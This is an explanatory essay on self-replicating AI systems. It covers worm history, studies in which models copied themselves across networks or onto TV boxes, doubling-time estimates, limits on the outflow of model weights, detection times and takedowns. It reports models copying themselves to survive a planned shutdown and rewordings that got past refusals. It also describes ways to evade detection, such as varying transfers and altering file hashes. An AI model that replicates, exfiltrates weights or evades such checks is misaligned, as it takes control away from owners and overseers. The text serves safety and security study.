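The Code Red worm infected about 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. It was about 4 kB long and doubled roughly every 37 minutes. Logistic growth at that rate, starting from one infected machine, would reach 90% of those servers in 13.3 hours, which is close to what happened. Few vulnerable servers were left by the end of the day. The worm then stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking a White House web address.

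The Slammer worm, which spread in January 2003, was 376 bytes long and fit into a single packet. It sent that packet to one address after another without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Moore and colleagues found that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of at least 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes. By the formula, this should have taken less than three minutes. It took longer because the worm's own traffic filled the networks, which slowed its growth before it ran out of machines to infect. Network operators then blocked the traffic. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be infected again.

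The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages that GitHub runs. When it reached a developer's computer, it used the developer's publishing rights to release infected versions of their packages. The worm was more than 3 MB long, thousands of times the size of Slammer, and reached more than 500 packages within days. There seems to be no reliable figure for its doubling time, and the number of packages doesn't show how many computers it reached. GitHub ended the outbreak by removing the infected packages and blocking uploads that contained known parts of the worm, which it could do because every copy had to pass through npm. A second version spread through hundreds more packages that November.

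### Early tests of self-copying models

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when told to. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine of ten. With so few trials, the difference could be chance. In one scenario, the model was supposed to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, it had to make a copy that would make further copies. The models dealt with missing files and conflicting programs, sometimes by restarting the system. BGR stresses that the models were following instructions, so the study didn't test whether a model would copy itself unasked.

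Air and colleagues cite later work by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a model less than half as large, succeeded 70% of the time. The agent already had access to the target machine, which removed one of the harder steps.

RepliBench, published in 2025, tested the steps of self-replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies on other machines and keeping them running. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the website of a company that rents it out. The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, reports that the models had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. It also warns that a model that can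 do every task might still fail to do them in sequence.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten tries worked. A model that solves a task half of the time with ten tries may succeed in only about 7% of single tries. If a model must complete four steps in a row, has a 50% chance at each and can't go back, it completes all four only about 6% of the time.

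### Copying across a network

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group, tested these steps together in 2026. In each run, an agent on one machine had to gain control of a second machine running a deliberately vulnerable web application, install a model and a harness there, and get the new copy to answer. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Agents using Claude and GPT models can reach those models only through an API, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, whose weights take up about 119 GB.

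| Model that ran the agent | Model it installed | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |

The rates without refusals better indicate what a determined person could do with an open-weight model, because such a person can remove the refusals. In these tests, just rewording the task often stopped the model from refusing.

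Success rates also go out of date quickly. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, regards this trend as the new part of the study.

Several models transferred the weights more often than they got the copy to work. Opus 4.5 transferred the full set in 32 of 37 runs but got an answer from the copy in only six. GPT-5.1 transferred them 22 times but never produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in all 27 runs in which it started copying, and 16 of those copies worked. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers timing out and agents reaching the model's limit on input text, both of which a better harness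 might fix.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make more copies. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attempt on another machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At these rates, an agent with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries.

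These rates may have fallen because the later targets were harder, rather than because the model got worse as it was copied. Each hop had a different target with a different kind of weakness. Copies on the second hop gained control of the target 94% of the time, compared with 64% on the first, but they failed more often at later steps, such as transferring the weights and starting the server.

In one chain, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India without any human help after the first prompt. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the test. One chain is not enough to estimate a failure rate. No system made more than one copy, so there were four systems after three hops. If every system had kept copying itself at the same pace, there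 would have been eight.

### From one hop to a doubling time

The doubling time depends on how long an attempt takes and how often it succeeds. If every copy makes one attempt after another, each with the same chance of success, the number of copies grows by that percentage in each round:

doubling time = time per attempt × ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + success rate)

With 54 minutes per attempt and a success rate of 33%, the number of copies grows by a third every 54 minutes and doubles in about 130 minutes, provided that the copies never run out of targets. Other success rates give these results:

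| Success rate | Doubling time | Time from one copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| 33% | 2 hours 10 minutes | 22 hours |
| 19% | 3 hours 35 minutes | 36 hours |
| 6% | 10 hours 42 minutes | 4.4 days |

A system that fails in 94% of its attempts can still reach 1,000 copies within a week. The failures slow growth but don't stop it, assuming a failed attempt only delays the copy. In reality, a failure might also alert someone.

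The table leaves out Opus 4.6's 81% success rate because it would not carry over to the next generation. Opus installed a Qwen model, so its copies would succeed about as often as Qwen does. The 54 minutes is an average for successful hops, and failed attempts may take more or less time.

Growth could be faster if each copy worked on several targets at once. If each copy made two attempts at once and a third of attempts succeeded, the doubling time would fall from 130 minutes to 73. Reusing the settings that worked on one machine could also save time on the next.

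### Finding the next machine

Air and colleagues gave the agent each target's address and planted an easily exploited weakness in every target, with no defenses behind it. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Defenses would slow growth by lowering the success rate, and having to search for targets would slow it by making each attempt take longer.

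Finding a suitable server could take most of the time. The smaller Qwen models need a machine with an A100 GPU (80 GB of memory in these tests), and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two newer H100s. Few servers reachable from the internet have such hardware, and fewer still also have a weakness that the agent can use. The researchers think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

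If only one machine in 100 is suitable and the agent needs one minute to rule out each of the others, it spends about 99 minutes searching before each 54-minute attempt. At a 33% success rate, this raises the doubling time from 130 minutes to about six hours. If the agent could identify an unsuitable machine only by making a full attempt on it, the doubling time would be almost eight days. The speed at which a copy can reject unsuitable machines therefore matters about as much as how fast it can take over a suitable one.

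The supply of machines also limits the final size of the outbreak. If there were 10,000 suitable machines and the number of copies doubled every 130 minutes, the software would reach 90% of the machines in about a day and a half. After that, more copies would appear only as fast as new machines became vulnerable.

### Sharing one model among many machines

A self-copying system can use machines without a GPU if the copies on them query a model on another captured machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a system and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single A100. The system installed the model on each machine it captured that had a GPU. On other machines it installed only its own software,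 which used the nearest available model over the network.

Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, started from one machine and proceeded without human help. On average, the agents correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and installed a working copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

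Going from one copy to about 21 takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours if they are spread evenly over a week. The early doubling time was probably shorter, because easy targets soon start to run out in a network of 33 machines. One of the illustrated runs covers only 48 hours.

The agents put a working copy on about 88% of the machines they fully controlled. In Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of them, or 57%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different targets, harnesses and time limits. Still, a higher rate makes sense when most machines don't need a working installation of a large model. Guan and colleagues also let the agents return to difficult targets. They describe single attempts as fragile and credit much of the system's success to the number of copies that kept trying.

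In this design, patching may be less effective at ending an outbreak. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a fixed set of weaknesses, so machines with the right patch were safe from it. Guan and colleagues' agents chose a different approach for each machine. In three cases, they read public security notices and used a weakness published in 2026, after the model's training had ended. In the growth formula, the number of vulnerable machines is fixed, but for a system like this it can rise during the outbreak.

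Other conditions in the experiment also favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, whereas a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. No software tried to detect or stop the agents. At the start, the agents used models on GPU machines outside the network, which represented machines the worm had already captured. The test therefore shows how a worm that already has computing power might spread inside a company, but not how it would get its first GPU.

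### TV boxes with a model spread across them

Household devices are far more numerous than GPU servers and often have poor security. On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published experiments on whether a model could spread among such devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives a detailed account. Each test covered only part of the process.

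To test running a model on cheap hardware, the researchers split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers, so the calculation for every token had to pass through all the boxes in turn. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

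In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, had to set up unfamiliar machines. It got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from Apple computers to specialized AI chips.

The team tested spreading on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They left an access port open without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full sequence by itself. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as calling the result an upper limit on real-world success, because they had made the break-in trivial.

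In this test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each machine instead of copying itself. Its own weights take up more than 1 TB, far too much for the imitation TV boxes. The models small enough to fit on the devices could not do the whole job, so the test produced working copies of a small model but no new replicators.

### Notes that later copies inherit

Anthropic also let each generation leave notes on what had worked and failed. These notes are a simple case of the inherited changes that Hintze thought might let AI systems evolve without copying errors. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives a range of 61 to 84% for the later generations, so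 the improvement was probably less steady than iXBT's figure suggests.

If setup were the only step that could fail, raising its success rate from 45% to 84% would cut the doubling time from 1.9 attempts to 1.1, without any change to the weights. But notes about one kind of device may not help much with another, and wrong notes could spread the same way useful ones do.

### Why the doubling time would be days

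Anthropic estimated that setting up one new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma, based on the speed of the TV boxes and the number of tokens setup required. Most of that time is due to the slow hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's range corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A server generating 50 tokens per second would produce that many in 33 to 70 minutes, close to the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues' agents needed for a copy.

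NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as expecting "a doubling time of days". The doubling-time formula gives a similar result. At 28 to 51 hours per attempt and success rates of 45 to 84%, copies would double every 32 to 95 hours. These figures cover only setup time, so finding devices and breaking into them would add to it. If a model needs 15 boxes, the system must take over all 15 before it has one more working copy.

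Anthropic compared this with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes, that criminals assembled with ordinary malware. At 15 boxes per copy, two million such boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but together they would do only about as much work as 40 H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware points out that agents would need around 6,300 years of working time to set up two million devices, even at 28 hours each.

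That total makes growth look slower than it would be, because the number of agents doing the work keeps rising. Going from one device to two million takes about 21 doublings, or about two months if the number doubles every three days and there are enough suitable devices. Defenders would have far more time to react than they did with Slammer, which reached its targets in ten minutes. The spread would also be easier to notice, because the weights and the constant traffic between machines that share a model are large compared with a worm's few hundred bytes.

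The researchers expect the gap between capable models and small ones to close soon. They project that if models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their past rate, one could be capable enough by the end of 2026. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many general benchmarks, so a model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be better or worse at this particular task. It would also still be slow on a TV box. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centers, where the hardware is much faster.

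### Three ways to build a self-copying system

Self-copying AI systems differ mainly in where the model runs. It can run on the same machine as each copy, on another captured machine, or on the servers of a company that sells access to it. The location determines how much data the system must transfer each time it spreads to a new machine, and which resource eventually limits its growth.

| | Own weights | Shared model | Commercial model |
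|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a new machine | About 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | The agent's software, plus the weights if the machine has a GPU | Up to about 1 MB of text; the harness is a public download |
| Hardware | A GPU with enough memory | Almost anything that can reach a captured GPU | Almost anything with an internet connection |
| Pace | 30 to 60 minutes per successful copy | 20.4 of 33 machines in seven days, on average | No published measurement |
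| What limits growth | Reachable machines with GPUs | Capacity of the captured GPUs | Money and access to the provider |

A copy with its own weights is the hardest to make but doesn't depend on anyone else afterwards. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent identified the Qwen weights as public and had the new machine download them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the old one. That wouldn't work for a stolen closed model unless someone had already posted its weights.

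Sharing a model lets copies run on many more machines, but the copies compete for the same GPUs. Suppose a captured GPU server generates 1,000 tokens per second, and each agent needs 20 of them to work at full speed. The server can support 50 agents. With 500 agents, each would get a tenth of the tokens it needs, and attempts would take up to ten times as long. So the number of small machines might grow quickly at first, but long-run growth would depend on how fast the system captured new GPUs. Guan and colleagues' agents could switch to another GPU machine if theirs failed, which protected them against the loss of a single server but did not add capacity.

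Agents that are defined by a few text files and call a commercial model could in principle spread fastest, because each copy requires sending little data. A reader commenting on *Personality Self-Replicators* compared them to species that produce many offspring with little effort, and predicted that they would almost immediately fill any niche that can support them. The reader gave even odds of seeing such agents by the end of 2026.

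The number of agents such a niche can support depends on money. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and each copy costs $5 a day for its server and its use of the model. The money pays for one agent for 200 days or 200 agents for one day, so without new income, faster copying only uses up the money sooner. An agent could also steal what it needs. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the Anthropic researchers on the possibility of a model that scams people for computing credits, and NDTV quotes them on faster replicators that steal other people's API keys. The researchers did not include either kind of agent in their experiments. Like Shai-Hulud, which needed npm, these agents would depend on a service that someone else controls.

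The designs can be combined. Guan and colleagues' worm carried its weights to some machines and shared them with others. A system could also use a commercial model for the difficult work of getting into a new machine and a small local model for everything else. This would save money and keep the copy running if it lost access to the provider, though it probably could not spread further.

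## Limiting and detecting the outflow of weights

A closed model can spread beyond its developer's control only after its weights have left the developer's network. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal, just as it slows down self-copying systems. A stolen password is a few bytes long and easily goes unnoticed in a company's traffic, but a large model takes up a terabyte or more. A typical answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes, so a developer can set an *outflow limit*, a cap on how much data may leave the protected network in a given time, that lets the answers out but makes stealing the weights slow.

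Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In the extreme version, a single cable with limited capacity connects the machines to the outside world, so even an intruder who controls every machine can't send data faster than the cable allows. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

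### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible time is:

days to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ allowed outflow per day

With an outflow cap of 20 GB a day, a 1 TB model takes 50 days to copy out. If the intruder first quantizes the weights from 16 bits to 4, the file is a quarter of the size and takes 12.5 days.

An intruder can go this fast only by using the entire cap, which would leave nothing for customers. A reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about the paper, pointed out that someone would surely notice if every request failed for a whole day. If customers normally use 15 of the 20 GB, an intruder who takes only what they leave unused gets 5 GB a day and needs 200 days for the full file, or 50 for the quantized one. But a cap needs some room for busy periods, and an intruder can use that room when the service is quiet.

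The main difficulty is that a popular service sends out a lot of text. The post estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so a cap just high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by only one day. Another commenter used Google's published figures and a guess about how much of the total was output to estimate that each data center outputs 1 to 10 TB a day and that a model is 1 to 10 TB. Those ranges give a delay of between 2.4 hours and ten days.

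This defence will probably weaken over time. According to the same commenter, the amount of text Google's models processed each month doubled between May and July 2025. If every year a developer has to double its cap and the file needed for a given level of ability shrinks by half, the 50 days become 12.5 after one year and about three after two. The largest models are still growing, which helps protect them, but a thief may be satisfied with a smaller one.

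Compressing the answers allows a lower cap. In the method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the machines on both sides of the cap run the same small language model, which predicts each next token. A likely token then takes very little data to send:

bits needed = −log₂(predicted probability)

A token with a predicted probability of 90% takes only 0.15 bits to encode. On real chatbot conversations, this kind of compression reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and to 9% with adapters trained on particular topics. Lossless compression only shrinks 16-bit weights to about 70% of their original size. With the adapters, a service that sends 1 TB of text a day could lower its daily cap to 90 GB. A 1 TB model would then take 11 days to steal, though still less than three days if the thief quantized it first.

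The researchers also tried a much stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model outside the cap writes the answer and asks the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected network. The arrangement closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones. According to the post, the scheme is not ready for real services.

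A cap protects only large files. In the post's example, a team runs a public model with a private adapter of 10 to 200 MB and sends out about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, the adapter could leave in 20 minutes to seven hours. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

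### What developers have promised

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" outflow limits in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections it first applied to Claude Opus 4. The limits are among more than 100 new controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic says it expects the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone notices. It also says working on the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

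The standard is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It does not cover governments that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who already have access to the systems that handle the weights.

There seems to be no public figure for Anthropic's cap and no published test of how much data an intruder could get past it. Anthropic says that outside auditors examined its initial design and suggested important improvements, and it holds several general security certificates. This is some independent evidence about the company's security, but very little about this control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them, and expresses doubt that Anthropic could withstand corporate spies at those companies. This is also an outsider's judgment, made without an inspection.

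A commentary on a more recent company document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. It also explains that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 comes with more software to block dangerous requests, but anyone who stole its weights would get Mythos 5.

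AI companies' promises about self-copying have become weaker. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model, and that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. Other dangerous abilities can still trigger protection of the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known yardstick for such promises comes from RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report mentions at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had already leaked. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

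| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage; software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on output rate, enforced by hardware |
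| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The limits at SL4 have to be in hardware because RAND assumes that attackers at this level can take over any software. Some of the experts thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The traffic estimates above suggest that both groups could be right about different systems. A research cluster that sends out little besides test results can have a very low cap, but a data center serving millions of customers needs a higher one.

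RAND also warns that securing one copy of the weights doesn't help if another copy is less secure. This is a problem for a company that needs dozens of copies to serve its customers.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. A 2026 draft standard turns SL5 into detailed requirements. It puts weights in "enclaves", each within a single building. Its *Prevent Exfiltration* control requires a hardware-enforced cap on all data leaving an enclave, set according to the model's size. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave; otherwise, developers must find another defence. They can reduce the outflow by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them, or by moving systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave. *Security architecture*,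 another part of the standard, requires anything too big for the cap to travel on encrypted disks, which would make training a model across several sites much harder.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses one-way data links. RAND says developers could build it today, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it allows little connectivity and its software is fixed. The US standards agency NIST has published a draft on AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

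All of these are proposals or benchmarks, and none certifies that a company has reached a given level. RAND's SL4 includes regular tests in which people try to steal the weights, and the draft standard also requires such tests. If outsiders ran these tests and published how much data got out, the results would provide the missing evidence.

### Would anyone notice 100 GB?

An outflow limit protects only the networks that have one. Once a model has left those networks, or if it was open-weight from the start, detecting its spread depends on the networks it passes through.

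Several security practitioners think the size of a model's weights would reveal an attempt to copy them out. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Futurism, says that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every hacked machine would be like swinging "a ball and chain" in a china shop. Experts who spoke to Live Science also expected hundreds of gigabytes on a monitored network to look suspicious.

Air and colleagues agree that self-copying leaves traces, such as large transfers and unusual use of GPUs, but think that defenders would have trouble using them. Their agents moved the 119 GB of weights in four different ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Large transfers are also routine wherever people run AI models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant found that companies typically needed ten days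 to detect an intruder.

Their second point is stronger than it first looks, because the GPU servers that a self-copying model needs are mostly in places where people routinely download models. A 119 GB transfer would stand out in an ordinary office, but the office would probably have no computer that could run the model. However, GPU servers usually receive models rather than send them, so a 119 GB upload to an address the server has never contacted before would stand out even in a data center if somebody monitors outgoing traffic. An intruder might disguise the upload as ordinary traffic.

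The experiments can't answer this question, because the target machines were undefended. The best available evidence is how long real intruders stay hidden. The latest figures are worse than the one Air and colleagues used. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time intruders stayed hidden in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) explains that some attackers hide in devices such as routers, which ordinary security software doesn't monitor. However, 52% of victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43%.

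In 14 days, an agent that needs 54 minutes per copy could make more than 370 copies one after another. But 14 days is the median time to detection for intrusions of all kinds, most of which probably involve no transfers of this size, so it doesn't measure how quickly someone would notice a 119 GB transfer. A spreading system also gives many organizations a chance to notice it. If detection were equally likely at any time, a median of 14 days would mean a 5% chance of detection on the first day. If the system had been in 50 separate organizations for a day, the chance that at least one had noticed would be about 92%, though the other 49 might still not know.

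Noticing an intrusion can take far longer than responding to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a few contractors misused an access key to reach Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Nobody took any weights, but the access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes.

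For a developer with an outflow limit, the detection time determines how low the cap has to be:

highest safe cap = smallest useful copy ÷ time until someone stops the outflow

| What the thief needs | Cap if someone stops it after 14 days | Cap if someone stops it after 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 71 GB a day | 8.2 GB a day |
| The same weights, four times smaller | 18 GB a day | 2 GB a day |
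| 119 GB of weights | 8.5 GB a day | 1 GB a day |
| A 34 MB adapter | 2.4 MB a day | 0.3 MB a day |

A cap of 20 GB a day would protect the full 1 TB file from an intruder stopped after 14 days, but not the quantized version, which the intruder could copy in 12.5 days. Over 122 days, the cap would let out 2.4 TB, more than two full copies. Because half of all intrusions last longer than the median, a cautious developer would have to set a lower cap or detect intruders much faster. If the developer could reliably stop an outflow within a day, any cap below 250 GB a day would protect even the quantized file.

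A developer may also never find out whether a copy has left. Kutscher reports that intruders using one kind of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their network logs for only 90 days. By the time someone found such an intruder, the logs from the first ten months would be gone.

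## Stopping copies that are already out

How to stop a model that has left its developer's control depends on whether people are keeping and sharing the copies or the copies are spreading by themselves. If people are sharing them, the number grows only as long as more people want one, but nobody can delete the copies from other people's disks. Defenders can usually remove self-spreading copies from the machines they find, but they have to do it faster than new ones appear.

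### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers and public bodies that applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package a week later. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 236 GB and take a little over five hours to download at 100 Mbps.

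Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and began asking websites to remove copies. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, passed one such request on to a project's owner in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to respond in public. The company's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights.

On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the models. Meta said in its notice that most of the other users' copies of the repository infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the network. By then the models had been on BitTorrent for about two and a half weeks. Removing the script made the models harder to find but did not stop BitTorrent users from sharing the files.

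People were already altering the models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, which could run a 4-bit version of LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In April another group released Vicuna as a file of differences to add to LLaMA's weights, which avoided distributing the original weights. Some of this work would have happened without the leak, since researchers could get the models from Meta, but anyone with a leaked copy could use the results.

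In June US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of the release and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their view that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". The next month Meta let almost anyone download the model's successor, Llama 2, so there was little reason left to pursue copies of the first model.

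### What a takedown achieves

When a hub removes a model, new users can't download it there, but everyone who already has the files keeps them. Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads a day and the hub removes it after 17 days. If nine out of ten people who look for it afterward give up, new copies fall to 100 a day. The 17,000 existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload the model again.

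Image models have reappeared online after being taken down. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, and other users soon put up copies. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may well have made most of them harder to find. Nobody knows how many people kept private copies. There seems to be no published count of the models that hubs remove, or of those that reappear.

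A takedown should work better for a large model than for a small adapter, because the large model takes much longer to upload again. Acting early also helps, because fewer people will have finished downloading.

### Recognizing a model that comes back

A hub can block repeat uploads by comparing the hash of each new file with a list of banned hashes. This takes few resources and catches the same file uploaded under another name, but it fails if someone changes even one bit of the file.

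Comparing the hashes of Hugging Face's 64 kB chunks would be somewhat harder to evade. A 1 TB file has about 15.6 million chunks, and changing one bit alters only one of them, so the rest would still match the banned file. But an uploader who knew about the check could change one unimportant bit in every chunk, or about two bits per million, which is too few to noticeably affect the model. Quantization also changes nearly every chunk, even if the uploader isn't trying to hide anything.

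Provenance matching compares the numbers themselves, so it can also recognize quantized and lightly fine-tuned copies. A hub has the files, so it could compare the weights directly, and it wouldn't need to read all of them. For two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers centered on zero, the typical cosine similarity is:

chance similarity ≈ 1 ÷ √n

If 10,000 weights are compared at matching positions, the correlation between unrelated models would typically be about 0.01 in size, while a quantized copy's correlation with the original would normally be above 0.9. Even this small sample would be enough to distinguish most quantized copies from unrelated models.

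The check would still miss an encrypted archive, and reordering the units in each layer would defeat the simplest version. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights, so the hub would have to rely on the uploader's description. A match also shows only where a model came from, so someone would still have to decide whether a ban should cover that derivative. The check would not affect files that people exchange outside the hub.

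### Withdrawal and recall under EU law

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that the provider of a *general-purpose* model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, the power has applied since 2 August 2026.

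Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, providers that don't comply with a Commission request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given serious grounds for concern. Article 92 lets it carry out such evaluations with independent experts and with access to the model. However, Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation before a recall.

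It is less clear what recalling a model would involve. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall only for AI systems, as getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The original proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Title I*, mentioned only returning the system to the provider, but returning a file leaves the sender with a copy. The final wording suits software better, though regulators may not apply it to models.

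A company that runs a model only on its own servers can comply fully with a shutdown order by switching the model off. Because every request goes through those servers, the company can also cut off only some users. In mid-2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

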